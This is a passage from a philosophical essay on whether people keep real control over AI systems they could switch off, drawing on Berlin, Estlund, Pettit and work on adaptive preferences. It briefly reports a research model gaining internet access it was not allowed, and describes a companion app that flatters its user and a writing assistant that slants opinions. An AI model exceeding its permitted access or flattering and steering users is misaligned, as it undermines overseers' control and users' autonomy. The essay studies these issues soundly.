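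That explanation fits the Polish case badly, because the program had serious faults. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) re-analysed it in *Are the algorithms misleading?* and concluded that it failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, a statistical method for measuring traits such as motivation. They had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analyses. These faults do not show how many people were given the wrong profile, or that counsellors would have chosen better ones, but they make it very unlikely that counsellors left 99.4% of profiles unchanged because the profiles were right.

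Without evidence like this, we can learn almost nothing from the override rate. In a hypothetical example, two job centres each handle 10,000 people and change 58 profiles, a rate of 0.58%.

| | Centre A | Centre B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profiles the computer got wrong | 60 | 1,000 |
| Wrong profiles that counsellors corrected | 54 | 40 |
| Right profiles that counsellors changed by mistake | 4 | 18 |
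| Share of the computer's errors that counsellors caught | 90% | 4% |
| Wrong profiles left at the end | 10 | 978 |

Centre A has a good program and alert staff, while Centre B has a bad program and staff who miss almost all its mistakes. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to check the profiles that counsellors accepted as well as the ones they changed. Experienced counsellors could reassess a random sample, with plenty of time and without seeing the computer's result. They would sometimes disagree, since nobody can be certain whether a particular person would have benefited from a training course, but how much they disagreed would also be informative.

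An auditor could also slip deliberately wrong profiles into the queue and count how many the counsellors caught, as long as somebody corrected the rest before they affected anyone. This would measure alertness directly, though staff who knew about the test might be more careful than usual.

Neither check would explain why counsellors let errors through. To find out, the ministry could have stopped requiring written justifications for overrides at some randomly chosen centres. If overrides had risen there, the paperwork had been holding counsellors back. If not, the ministry could next have given counsellors more time, or told them which kinds of case the program tended to get wrong. If counsellors had time, knew about the errors and could fix them with one click, but still left them alone, that would be good evidence that they no longer wanted to overrule the program.

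### Deciding before seeing the computer's answer

Another approach is a judgment-first interface, which hides the computer's answer until the official has recorded her own. She can't simply accept what is on the screen, and the record shows whether she already agreed with the computer or changed her answer to match it.

Suppose an official handles 1,000 cases and overrides the computer in six. If her own first answers matched the computer's in 994 cases, she overrode it every time she disagreed. If they matched in only 800, she disagreed 200 times and accepted the computer's decision in 194 of them. The override rate is 0.6% either way. Accepting those decisions may still have been sensible if the computer was usually right in the 200 cases. An auditor would need to check those cases to find out, but that is far less work than checking all 1,000.

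This approach requires the official to do all the work the computer was supposed to save her, and then compare the two answers. Staff with five minutes per person would have good reason to resent it, and a ministry that bought the software to save time might not get its money's worth. The interface also records every disagreement, including those where the official turns out to be wrong, and the Polish counsellors were reluctant to go on record even when they thought they were right. Some officials would probably learn to guess the computer's answer and enter that.

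Officials could instead record their own judgment before seeing the computer's decision in a random one in twenty cases, which would keep most of the information for a fraction of the work. This would not protect people in the other cases unless it kept officials more alert in general.

Some extra effort may be worthwhile anyway. Buijsman and colleagues recommend adding the right kind of friction to decision-support tools, mainly to stop the tools from quietly changing what professionals value. The Polish software required a lot of extra effort, but only from counsellors who disagreed with the computer. If counsellors had been asked for their own view first, agreeing with the computer would also have taken some thought.

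## Does an option that nobody would use still give control?

Counsellors at Polish job centres could change any profile the software gave a jobseeker, but they almost never did, largely because overriding it took time they did not have. Suppose the ministry had removed the paperwork, given counsellors an hour per person and told them which cases the software tended to get wrong, and the counsellors had still left every profile alone. They would seem to have had control, since each profile would have stood only because a counsellor let it stand. But a jobseeker in the wrong profile would have been no better off than if counsellors had been unable to change it.

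Philosophers have long studied closely related problems, mostly in debates about freedom and responsibility rather than about computers.

### Doors that stay open

Isaiah Berlin, a twentieth-century British philosopher, measured a person's freedom from interference by the doors that are open to them. *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* (Pettit, 2009) contrasts this view with Thomas Hobbes's. Hobbes's critic John Bramhall asked whether a man is free to play tennis if someone has closed the door of the court without his knowledge. Hobbes replied that the closed door does not hinder the man until he wants to play. Berlin objected that if freedom only meant that nobody stops us from doing what we want, a prisoner could free himself by no longer wanting to leave. He concluded that freedom must depend on which doors are open, including the ones a person has no wish to go through.

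The same reasoning supports the view that an option people never use still gives them control. If people who are denied an option don't become freer by ceasing to want it, it is hard to see how ceasing to want an available option could make them less free. On this view, an Instagram user who no longer cares about the chronological feed is just as free to switch to it as she was when she wanted it.

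Berlin was wary of the main rival view, which he called positive liberty and which identifies freedom with mastery of oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* illustrates it with a motorist whom nobody obstructs but whose craving for cigarettes determines where he drives. He would rather be rid of the craving but is failing to control it. Berlin worried that rulers could use this idea to override what people say they want in the name of what they "really" want. The idea also doesn't fit very well for people who have lost the wish to undo a change because, unlike the motorist, they have no complaint about their own desires.

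Berlin's standard is still more demanding than formal reversibility. He also counted how open each door is, and a setting that resets whenever the user reopens the app, as Meta's did in the Netherlands, is less open than one that keeps the user's choice. Pettit describes several ways of interfering with a choice, including hiding an option and deceiving or manipulating someone into avoiding it. On his account, a company that designed a chatbot to talk its users out of leaving would interfere with their choice even though they could still leave. Habits that nobody set out to create would not count as interference.

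Pettit also thinks that open doors are not enough if somebody else can close them at will. His argument follows Berlin's. If a person were free whenever the doorkeeper felt friendly, she could free herself by flattering the doorkeeper, which is as absurd as a prisoner freeing himself by giving up his wishes. OpenAI was this kind of doorkeeper for the people who wanted GPT-4o. It let them keep the model for six months, then changed its mind and took it away. That is a good reason to care who controls whether a change can be undone, but not a reason to think that people lose freedom when they stop wanting to undo it.

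Berlin's argument therefore holds for freedom, but control may require more than freedom. For example, a passenger asleep next to the emergency brake is free to pull it, but she isn't controlling the train.

### Unwilling and unable

According to the conditional analysis of ability, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore in 1912, a person can do whatever she would do if she chose to. On this view, a town can switch off its AI traffic system if it would succeed when it decided to, however unlikely it is to decide that.

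Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, defends a version of this. He counts a person as able to do something if she would generally succeed if she tried and persisted. The word "generally" excludes lucky successes. Someone might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack at the first attempt, but nobody has the ability to do it. A person can be able to do something even if she is unlikely to try, or if it is impossible for her to try. Estlund imagines a man, Joe, who is so uncaring that he will never try to help his neighbour. Joe can still help, because he would tend to succeed if he tried.

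Estlund's main example is Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the road. Bill is too selfish to bring himself to dispose of it properly, but he has no phobia or illness and could otherwise do so easily. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill to claim that his selfishness releases him from the duty not to dump rubbish. Estlund then imagines a queue behind Bill of people who are selfish in the same way and want the same exemption. They would all get the same answer, even if the queue contained every human being. By the same reasoning, if one person who can't be bothered to turn off an AI recommender system is still able to, so is a whole country of such people.

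The argument relies on the principle that people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do. Bill plainly has a duty not to dump his rubbish, so he must be able to stop. Most of us are surer of that duty than of any theory of ability, so Estlund's starting point seems much more secure than that of a critic who insists that Bill is unable to stop and concludes that he has no duty. The argument therefore helps most where there is a clear duty. An official whose job is to check a computer's decisions can't excuse herself by saying that she has stopped caring whether they are right. People who enjoy a chatbot have no general duty to give it up, so with them we would have to rely on the definition of ability alone.

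Estlund also limits what follows from his argument, and this limit matters more for AI than the argument itself. He borrows the case of Professor Procrastinate from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor ought to accept a book review and write it, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. Estlund says that the professor's laziness doesn't remove his duty to accept and write the review. Whether he should accept, given that he won't write it, is a separate question, and some philosophers think he should refuse.

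Estlund treats institutions the same way. A society can have an obligation to set up an arrangement and comply with it, even if it would be a mistake to set it up knowing that nobody will comply. He calls institutional proposals worthless if they ignore how people will behave. A right to switch off an automated system is a proposal of this kind. It may protect nobody, even if officials could and should use it.

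### People who cannot choose

The best-known objection to the conditional analysis comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, in an example quoted in Southwood and Gilabert's *Ability and Volitional Incapacity* (2016). Someone offers a man a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to the red ones, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and cannot bring himself to choose one. It may still be true that he would have taken a red one if he had chosen to. The conditional analysis therefore implies that he is able to take one, which looks wrong. Susan Wolf gives a similar case of a woman attacked in a dark street who would scream if she chose to, but is too frightened even to consider it.

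Kadri Vihvelin, who defends the analysis, replies that Wolf's victim is able to scream, since she knows how and doesn't have laryngitis. Vihvelin says the victim lacks the ability to bring herself to scream, and that we confuse the two abilities.

Southwood and Gilabert argue that Vihvelin's reply fails on either reading of "bringing herself to". If it means choosing after deliberation, the victim may be unable to bring herself to scream and still able to scream, because she might scream without deliberating. But an analysis that defines ability by what people would do after deliberating gives the wrong result in other cases. Someone may be able to catch a cricket ball that a friend throws at her as she comes through the door, even though the ball would break a vase before she finished deliberating. If the phrase instead means choosing in any way at all, a person who can't choose has no way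 left to perform the action, and it is hard to see in what sense she is able to do it. Southwood and Gilabert conclude that anyone who wants to keep the conditional analysis needs a different defence.

Estlund sets aside phobias, addictions and compulsions, so Lehrer's man isn't a counterexample to his argument. But the case raises the question of how many people who leave an AI system running are like Lehrer's man and how many are like Bill.

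Estlund notes that many people who seem unable to motivate themselves to do something can do it when the incentives change, which offers a rough test. Modest payments got most of Zhao and colleagues' daily ChatGPT users to stop for two weeks, and METR's developers to do many tasks by hand, so these people were reluctant rather than incapable. The chatbot users on Reddit who kept relapsing are closer to Lehrer's case, but they wanted to stop. Hardly anyone in the evidence so far has both lost the wish to go back and become unable to choose it, so Lehrer's objection applies to only a small part of the problem.

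Southwood and Gilabert tentatively suggest a broader reading, on which being incapable of a choice means being robustly disposed not to make it. A country that would keep an AI system running through one scandal after another might then count as incapable of choosing to stop, and so might Bill. The people harmed by the system are in the same position whether or not we call the country incapable, because what matters for them is how robustly the country is disposed to keep the system running.

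### Control on standby

Under Pettit's idea of virtual control, an unused option can give control if people would use it when things went badly enough. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, developed the idea to solve a problem in economics. Economists explain much of what people do by self-interest, but people mostly help friends, return calls and vote out of habit, politeness or loyalty. Pettit suggests that people usually act this way without considering their self-interest, and start to consider it when a habit threatens to harm them seriously.

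Pettit compares this with a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. If nothing disturbs the ball, it never touches the posts, and they play no part in its movement. But they explain why it would stay on course if something knocked it sideways. He finds a similar idea in the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that a habit that stopped serving a person's desires would be "overridden and corrected by conscious reasoning".

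By this standard, a driver who follows a navigation app every day still controls his route if he would ignore the app when he saw it was sending him towards a flooded road, but not otherwise.

The condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because somebody has to notice that something is wrong. Pettit lists signals that could alert them: the situation is unusual, the person has had a bad experience before, other people in the same position are doing better, or the habit has begun to drift. The developers in METR's first trial were slower with AI but believed they were faster, so nothing alerted them. And when everyone in a profession adopts the same tools, nobody is left whose better results without them could serve as a warning.

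Pettit's alarm also depends on the person's own interests. In the Polish case, a wrong profile harmed the jobseeker, so a counsellor attentive to their own interests had no reason to be alarmed. When one person holds the option and another suffers the harm, virtual control needs someone who will be alarmed on behalf of the person harmed. The Panoptykon Foundation and the ombudsman did this for Polish jobseekers.

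Chin and colleagues seem to disagree with Pettit, since they call being in control "an active state" that requires someone or something to be performing actions. Taken strictly, this would mean that the homeowner who never touches her fire extinguisher has no control over fires in her kitchen. The disagreement is smaller if sensing counts as acting. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening, and someone who leaves her extinguisher on the wall can still sense a fire with her nose or a smoke alarm. A heavy sleeper with an extinguisher and no alarm has only the means to intervene, which is the only part of the loop that formal reversibility guarantees.

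### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza go further than Pettit in separating control from open options. They imagine a learner driver who turns right in a car with two sets of controls. The instructor is happy with the turn and does nothing, but would have steered the car right if the learner had tried to go anywhere else. The learner could not have made the car go left, but she still guided it. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control, which requires that the process behind an action be the person's own and respond to reasons.

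The learner in Fischer and Ravizza's example has control despite having no alternative. The reverse is true of people who could turn off a harmful AI system but would leave it running. If Fischer and Ravizza are right, having an alternative is not what gives people control.

But Fischer and Ravizza's standard for responding to reasons is too low for this purpose. They require people to recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand, and to be capable of acting on at least one sufficient reason to do otherwise. Take a man who lets an AI adviser manage his savings. He recognises that losing half of them would be a reason to stop, but he would stop only if the adviser told him to burn his house down. He passes the test because there is a reason he would act on. This standard makes sense for deciding when it is fair to hold people responsible, which was Fischer and Ravizza's question.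 It does seem fair to hold this man responsible for losing his money, but we would not say that his savings were under control.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven built on this work in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which they wrote with autonomous weapons in mind. They move the requirement from the person to the whole system of machines, people and organisation. Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Their tracing condition requires at least one person involved to understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for it.

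Software that schedules a hospital's operations shows how tracking works. The surgeons believe that the sickest patients should go first. If the software moves a patient forward when her test results get worse, it tracks that reason. If it favours short operations because they fill the day neatly, it does not track that reason, even if a manager could rearrange the list at any time. The Polish program failed in this way with homeless people, because its list of answers did not include homelessness, so homelessness could not affect the score.

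Tracking doesn't depend on whether anyone would press the button. A scheduling system that always put the sickest patients first would satisfy the condition even if the manager had long since stopped looking at the list. This is attractive, because patients would still get the good list they need. Over time, though, the system can stop tracking what the surgeons care about, for example because the supplier updates the software or the hospital starts treating a new group of patients. Somebody then has to notice and be willing to act. Without such a person, a system can satisfy the tracking condition for years, but only luck will keep it satisfied indefinitely.

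### Two reasons for doing nothing

Most of this disagreement comes from two different ways of leaving an option unused. People may have had no good reason to use it, or they may be disposed not to use it even if they had one. Suppose that two cities let AI systems decide how much home care each elderly resident receives. Both councils can return to human assessors, but the systems have worked well and neither council has done so in five years. Their records over that time are identical, but one council would drop its system if it began to neglect people, and the other would keep it even then.

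Berlin and Estlund are right that both councils have the option and are able to use it. Pettit, and Fischer and Ravizza, give us grounds to say that only one of them has control. The councils differ in what they would do in a bad year, so counting how often they intervened in good years can't reveal the difference. Low override rates are hard to interpret for the same reason.

The difference is also a matter of degree. The chance that a change gets undone when it should be is the chance that the council would try to go back when it had good reason to, multiplied by the chance that it would succeed if it tried. Suppose City A has kept its old assessors on the payroll and rehearses a return to them every spring, but its councillors have become very comfortable with the AI system. City B has let most of its assessors go, but its councillors still argue about the system.

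| Invented figures | City A | City B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that going back succeeds, if the council tries | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Chance that the council tries, when it has good reason | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Chance that the change is undone, when there is good reason | 0.019 | 0.30 |

City A looks better prepared if we check only equipment and staffing, but City B is about 16 times as likely to go back when it should. If a good reason to go back lasted ten years and each council decided afresh every year, with the same chances each time, City A would have about a 17% chance of going back at some point and City B about 97%.

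Getting better at reversing a change achieves very little when people have almost no will to reverse it. If City A perfected its rehearsals and raised its chance of success from 0.95 to 1, the product would rise only from 0.019 to 0.02. If it instead raised its chance of trying from 0.02 to 0.10, the product would rise fivefold to 0.095. For City B, better preparation is well worth the effort, since raising its chance of success to 0.95 would lift the product from 0.30 to 0.475.

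The calculation treats the two chances as fixed, but in practice each affects the other. Councillors who think going back would fail are less likely to try. And a council that never intends to go back will eventually cut the budget for rehearsals, so City A's 0.95 probably won't last. The city would then lose the ability to go back because it had lost the wish to, and after a few years an observer might see only that it lacked assessors and blame the cost of hiring them.

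A high product is not enough for control either. Suppose City C tosses a coin each year and tries to go back if it lands heads. It tries half the time when there is good reason, as City B does, so with the same chance of success it also scores 0.30. But it also tries half the time when there is no good reason, and its residents lose a good service for nothing. Measuring control therefore requires knowing how often people try to go back with good reason and how often they try without one. For City B, the first figure is 0.50 and the second might be 0.05. That difference makes its council responsive to reasons, whereas City C tries equally often in both cases.

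Berlin might object that multiplying by the chance of trying repeats Hobbes's mistake, because it lets people's wishes decide how much an open door is worth. Pettit's lecture puts the dispute in terms of probabilities. For Hobbes, a person becomes freer as the chance of running into interference falls. If door A is open, door B is locked, and she is equally likely to want either, that chance is 0.5. If she trains herself never to want B, the chance falls to zero and she counts as free. In the calculation for the two cities, giving up a wish never improves the result, so Berlin's prisoner could not gain control by ceasing to want to leave his cell. If going back is impossible, the product is zero whatever the council wants, and if going back is possible, losing the will to do it lowers the product.

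### How this differs from feasibility

Political philosophers use one of these two numbers, the chance that people would succeed if they tried, to assess proposals for reform. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith call an outcome feasible, roughly speaking, if people could achieve it, and they use this chance to compare how feasible different proposals are. On this measure, City A's return to human assessors is more feasible than City B's, at 0.95 against 0.60, even though City B is far more likely to return to them.

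We have good reason to leave out the chance that people will try when we judge whether a reform is feasible. If unwillingness made a reform infeasible, a government could defeat any demand for change by refusing to consider it. Slaveholders could have called abolition infeasible on the grounds that they were determined to prevent it. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's question, like Estlund's, suits someone deciding what may reasonably be asked of people.

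It suits a regulator less well. When a company argues that its AI system is safe to deploy because the customer can always switch it off, it is predicting what will happen if the system goes wrong. That prediction depends on the chance that the customer would try to switch it off as well as the chance that they would succeed. A company that quoted the 0.95 chance of success and left out the 0.02 chance of trying would be giving an accurate figure for the feasibility of reversal but a very misleading one for the protection it offers.

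One of the two numbers is also harder to find than the other. City A can learn how likely it is to succeed by rehearsing. A rehearsal can't show whether the council would act when it had good reason, because everyone in a rehearsal is following an instruction to switch. Better evidence might come from how the council handled smaller problems, such as whether it suspended one part of the system after complaints. The council could also write down in advance, while members still have doubts, which results would make it stop. If those results then appeared and the council explained them away, outsiders would have some evidence that it was unwilling to stop.

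### When the option belongs to a group

Treating a council as though it had a single will hides the effect of its voting rule. Suppose that nine councillors are each 60% likely to favour going back when there is good reason, and that they decide independently. If any one of them can order the return, the probability that it happens is above 99.9%. If a majority must agree, it is about 73%, and if all nine must agree, it is about 1%.

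Real councillors read the same reports and listen to one another, so their decisions would not be independent. If they always decided the same way, the probability would be 60% under every rule. Most real groups fall somewhere between full independence and complete agreement. We can't judge how likely a group is to undo a change from a survey of how its members feel about it. We could underestimate the chance if the rules let a few determined people undo the change, or overestimate it if the rules can block a reversal that almost everyone is willing to make.

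Sometimes the group has no rule for deciding. Most of the TikTok users whom Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed wanted a shared break, but it was nobody's job to call one. Chin and colleagues count this as a way of losing control, since a group that can't come together to choose goals can't set any. Estlund's queue doesn't help here, because it shows that each person can still act no matter how many others are unwilling, but no single student could take the campus off TikTok by trying.

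International politics has the same problem on a larger scale. Pettit, in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, describes the division of the world into states as "close to irreversible". Any one state could in principle give up its power, but none dares to, because others might take over its territory and population. The system would end only if all states agreed on an alternative and made sure the agreement held. Pettit thinks it makes little practical sense to tell humanity to abolish the system, since "there is no agent to which we can address a suitable prescription". An AI-driven change that spread through competing economies or armies could become similarly hard to undo, because no government could reverse it worldwide, even though each would keep the legal power to reverse it at home.

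A single organisation with the authority to decide can stop quickly. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August. OpenAI paused even though training its most advanced models is central to its business and its competitors had no obligation to stop too, which is good evidence that at least one AI developer would sometimes use its power to halt.

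The company would be very likely to succeed if it tried, though, because it would be stopping its own work on computers it controlled. Building a switch that could halt every training run at once would raise the already high chance of success, but it would not directly raise the chance that somebody gave the order.

The reason to stop would also be unusually clear. A model had gained access it was not supposed to have, and the people who found out worked for the organisation that could act. Most of the changes in the cases above happen without an incident, as users come to prefer a chatbot's advice or staff get used to accepting a score. Readiness to stop after a breach is therefore weak evidence of readiness to stop after a gradual decline, when no single day is noticeably worse than the one before.

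Such a pause would also not require the public to give anything up, since it would cover only models that nobody outside the company was using yet. By contrast, when OpenAI tried in August 2025 to withdraw a product that people were attached to, it backed down within days.

We also couldn't learn from a single pause how often the company stops when it has good reason, because we would need to know how often it had good reason and carried on. Outsiders can't count those cases unless the company reports them or lets independent assessors look. Counting would be even harder for a whole society, because people would first have to agree on when they had good reason to stop, and using the technology may have changed what they consider a good reason.

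## Should preferences changed by AI be taken at face value?

Even if using a technology can change what people consider a good reason to stop, the simplest response is to accept their stated preferences. On this view, people who are content with AI and know they could give it up have lost nothing. Earlier technologies, including writing, also changed what people want, and hardly anyone wishes to be rid of writing.

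In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns about writing through a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers it to King Thamus as a remedy for poor memory. Thamus replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being so. He adds that the inventor of an art is not the best judge of whether it will help or harm its users.

Thamus, the king in Plato's *Phaedrus* who warned that writing would weaken memory, was probably right, since few people today can recite an epic poem. Most of us still think writing was worth the loss. But nearly everyone who thinks so learned to read as a child, so their contentment with writing is the same kind of evidence as a chatbot user's contentment with chatbots. People who learn to read as adults provide better evidence, because they have lived both ways, and they seldom seem to want to go back. Cigarettes also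 changed what smokers wanted, though, and many smokers wish they had never started.

Two hypothetical people, who could both stop using AI tomorrow, show how hard it is to tell a good change from a bad one. Ines has been a programmer for twelve years. She used to enjoy puzzling over difficult code, but after two years with a coding agent she finds it tedious and would not go back. Callum moved to a new city to work night shifts and started talking to a companion app. A year later he prefers the app's company and has stopped calling his old friends. He says he has never been happier, and when he wonders whether he relies on the app too much, he asks the app.

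Buijsman and colleagues would probably worry more about Callum. They cite users of the companion app Replika who felt unable to go for a walk without it, though they think it may not be a problem if a programmer loses some ability to code alone but produces better code with AI. But what Ines enjoys has changed as well as what she can do, so her case would also be a problem under a rule that lost skills are harmless and changed values are not.

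### The fox and the open option

*Sour Grapes* (1983), by the social theorist Jon Elster, gives the classic account of how circumstances distort wants. The title comes from the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, and he thinks people do it unconsciously to escape the discomfort of wanting something unattainable. He contrasts it with character planning, in which people deliberately reshape their wants to fit their possibilities. For example, a pianist who will never play solo concerts might set out to enjoy accompanying singers.

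Elster argues against the utilitarian idea that a just society is one that satisfies people's wants. If only the fox's wants matter, nobody harms him by keeping the grapes from him, because he doesn't want them. Elster also points out that if people could adapt to anything, whatever we did would satisfy their wants, so trying to satisfy them would not help us choose what to do. Likewise, if Callum would have grown equally fond of any of ten companion apps, a developer cannot use his fondness for one of them to decide which to build.

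The rest of Elster's account fits AI less well. The fox stops wanting grapes he can't reach, but Callum still has his friends' numbers and Ines's old editor still works, so neither is escaping a wish they can't satisfy. Their wants changed because the new thing was easy and pleasant, which is closer to acquiring a taste.

The mismatch is smaller if people wrongly believe they have lost an option. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), the philosopher Ben Colburn attributes adaptive preferences to people's beliefs about what is unavailable. Suppose Ines wrongly thinks she can no longer write a large program unaided. She might decide that coding by hand was always drudgery, and so reject something she can still do. A few weeks of practice would test this explanation, because if it is right, her dislike should fade as her confidence returns.

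Past experiences can also lead people to turn down options that are clearly open to them. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of a study that followed British people born in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. Robeyns warns that a person may believe she should not choose an option she has, and that an observer who wants to respect her choices will then mistake the effect of that belief for a free decision.

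### When adaptation discredits a preference

The economist Amartya Sen gave a reason to discount some contented people's reports. Someone who is hungry, homeless and ill can still score highly on happiness if she has learned to take pleasure in "small mercies". The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes an Indian woman, Vasanti, who stayed with a husband who beat her because she thought women had to put up with it. Nussbaum holds that injustice, ignorance and unreflective habit can deform preferences until people no longer want things that everyone should be able to have.

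The philosopher Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences more precisely. She counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions that work against flourishing, and if we think they would not have formed it in better conditions. Her definition doesn't require a closed option, so it suits AI better than Elster's. Ines's preference fails the first criterion, since she has work, friends and good health. Callum's might meet all three. He sees almost nobody, he turned to the app when he was isolated, and he would probably not have become so devoted to it with friends nearby.

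Khader also warns against seeing adaptive preferences where there are none. Observers may blame someone's psychology for a problem in their circumstances. Callum, for example, may need his shifts to change more than he needs to want something else. Observers may also overlook a deliberate trade, such as Ines giving up some skill to gain time. Or they may fail to recognise a good life because it is unlike their own, as sociable researchers may do when they study people with few friends.

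Her definition probably excludes most AI users, because their basic flourishing is not at stake. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, found no measurable difference in emotional and social health between people who used a warm chatbot and people who used a cold one. A threat to basic flourishing is a sensible threshold for intervening in someone's life, but it misses some losses that matter. For example, everyone in a profession could stop caring whether they understood their work and still flourish.

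The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks others have been too quick to condemn adaptive preferences. People tend to like the food they grew up with and to grow fond of the careers that were open to them, and he sees nothing irrational in that. He would presume that an adaptive preference is worth pursuing unless the person would reject it on reflection.

Critics who call other people's preferences defective also risk paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes Uma Narayan's objection to treating women who accept restrictive customs as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". The Sufi Pirzadi women she writes about live in seclusion and veil in public. They admit that this limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they value the standing it gives them. Narayan would count a normal adult's choice as autonomous unless the person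 had a serious impairment or was literally coerced. Some people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o similarly objected to critics who called them deluded.

By Narayan's standard, Ines and Callum both choose autonomously. She wants to limit the state's interference in people's lives, which is a good reason for a government not to take away Callum's app but a poor reason for the app's developer to treat his devotion as proof that the app is good for him. The developer could doubt Callum's preference without overriding it, and could study what produced his contentment.

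### Endorsement on reflection

Bruckner's exception for preferences that people would reject on reflection draws on a common idea in philosophy that a desire is a person's own if she approves of it when she thinks about it. Colburn requires only that she would approve if she thought about it, so unreflective people can pass this test too. Ines passes easily, because she always cared more about finishing programs than typing them and is glad to finish more. But Callum also passes, because he is just as sure of his choice.

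Marilyn Friedman showed the weakness of judging a preference by whether the person approves of having it. Her example is a woman brought up to obey her husband, who does not want to wash the dishes but wishes she did not have such disobedient wants. By this test, her wish to be obedient takes priority, although the same upbringing produced it. Requiring her to approve of that wish too only raises the same problem about the new approval, and so on without end, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains.

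AI makes this problem more direct because it can take part in the reflection. Suppose Callum asks the app whether he depends on it too much, and it replies that everyone needs company and that he seems calmer than he did in the spring. The reply may be true, but the developer trained the app partly on what users like to hear, and Callum has few people to ask instead because he no longer calls his friends. The more he relies on the app, the more likely he is to ask it whether he relies on it too much. Ines is in less danger because she can ask colleagues, though many of them use the same agent and have changed in the same way.

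The wording of a question affects the answer, even when the questioner is neutral. Kanwal and Tran cite classic experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when researchers described its results in terms of survival than when they described the same results in terms of deaths. Callum might likewise endorse "having someone to talk to every night" but have doubts about "not having seen a friend since March", though both describe the same year.

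In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that someone whose values may change should decide as if she were a group made up of her earlier and later selves. This would prevent Callum's present self from deciding alone. However, somebody still has to choose how much weight each self gets, the same difficulty that Carroll and colleagues met when they modelled AI systems that change people's preferences. Pettigrew's method also works best for people who see the change coming, such as someone deciding whether to adopt a child, whereas Ines never decided whether to stop enjoying difficult code.

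### How the preference arose

John Christman, a philosopher who works on autonomy, judges a desire by its history. Mele (1993) quotes his three conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. Either the person paid attention to the development of the desire and did not resist it, or she would not have resisted it if she had paid attention. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection may explain why she didn't resist. Her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

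Suppose someone shows Ines a record of her two years with the agent, including the manager who praised her speed and the month when she stopped reading every line. She might wince at parts but would probably accept the whole. Callum's record would show that the app agreed with most of what he said and that he called his friends less each month. He might be horrified, or grateful that something had been there for him. A year ago, when he still missed his friends, he might have been more alarmed by the record than he would be today.

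Nobody can check what the earlier Callum would have done. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman concedes that such hypothetical tests are "notoriously problematic", because accidental factors could affect the imagined outcome. He also admits that people can judge a desire and its origins differently. Someone might love playing the piano but hate how he was taught. Callum could resent how the app won him over but be right to value having someone to confide in.

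The condition about self-reflection also assumes that bad influence stops people from thinking. Hypnosis and exhaustion do, but a companion app may encourage Callum to talk about his feelings for hours. He may reflect more than ever before, but in response to follow-up questions the app chooses.

Colburn calls an influence covert if it can explain a preference only while the person doesn't know about it. In his example, a cinema flashes images of ice cream too briefly for the audience to notice, and people come out wanting some. Anyone who finds out will either have their own reasons for wanting ice cream or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. In either case, the hidden images no longer explain a preference that the person sincerely holds.

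This suggests testing a preference by telling people how the system influences them and seeing whether the preference survives. Ines already knows that she likes the agent because it saves her effort, so she has little to discover. Callum thinks he likes the app because it understands him. If he learns that it agrees with nearly everyone, he may feel less understood.

Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a writing assistant that favoured one side. Their opinions afterwards leaned towards the side it favoured. Only 10% noticed the slant when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view. But an influence is not covert in Colburn's sense merely because people fail to notice it, and these figures don't show how many would have changed their minds again if told about the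 slant. People who learn of an influence may also invent reasons for a preference on the spot, and these can look just like reasons they had all along.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic faced a similar difficulty when they searched Claude conversations for people whose values the AI had distorted. They told the model that classified the conversations to look for explicit evidence that the AI had caused a change, such as users who felt "talked into" a moral position, or who fully adopted the AI's moral framing and later rejected it. This avoids blaming the AI whenever someone changes their mind. But these signs appear only if the user notices and objects, so the method would miss Callum unless he came to regret the past year.

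Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She considers a change legitimate to the extent that the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it. She compares three people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something and goes to concerts until he appreciates the music. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion to instil a love of jazz. The third watches videos that a recommender system keeps suggesting. Ammann finds the first change legitimate, the second illegitimate and the third somewhere in between.

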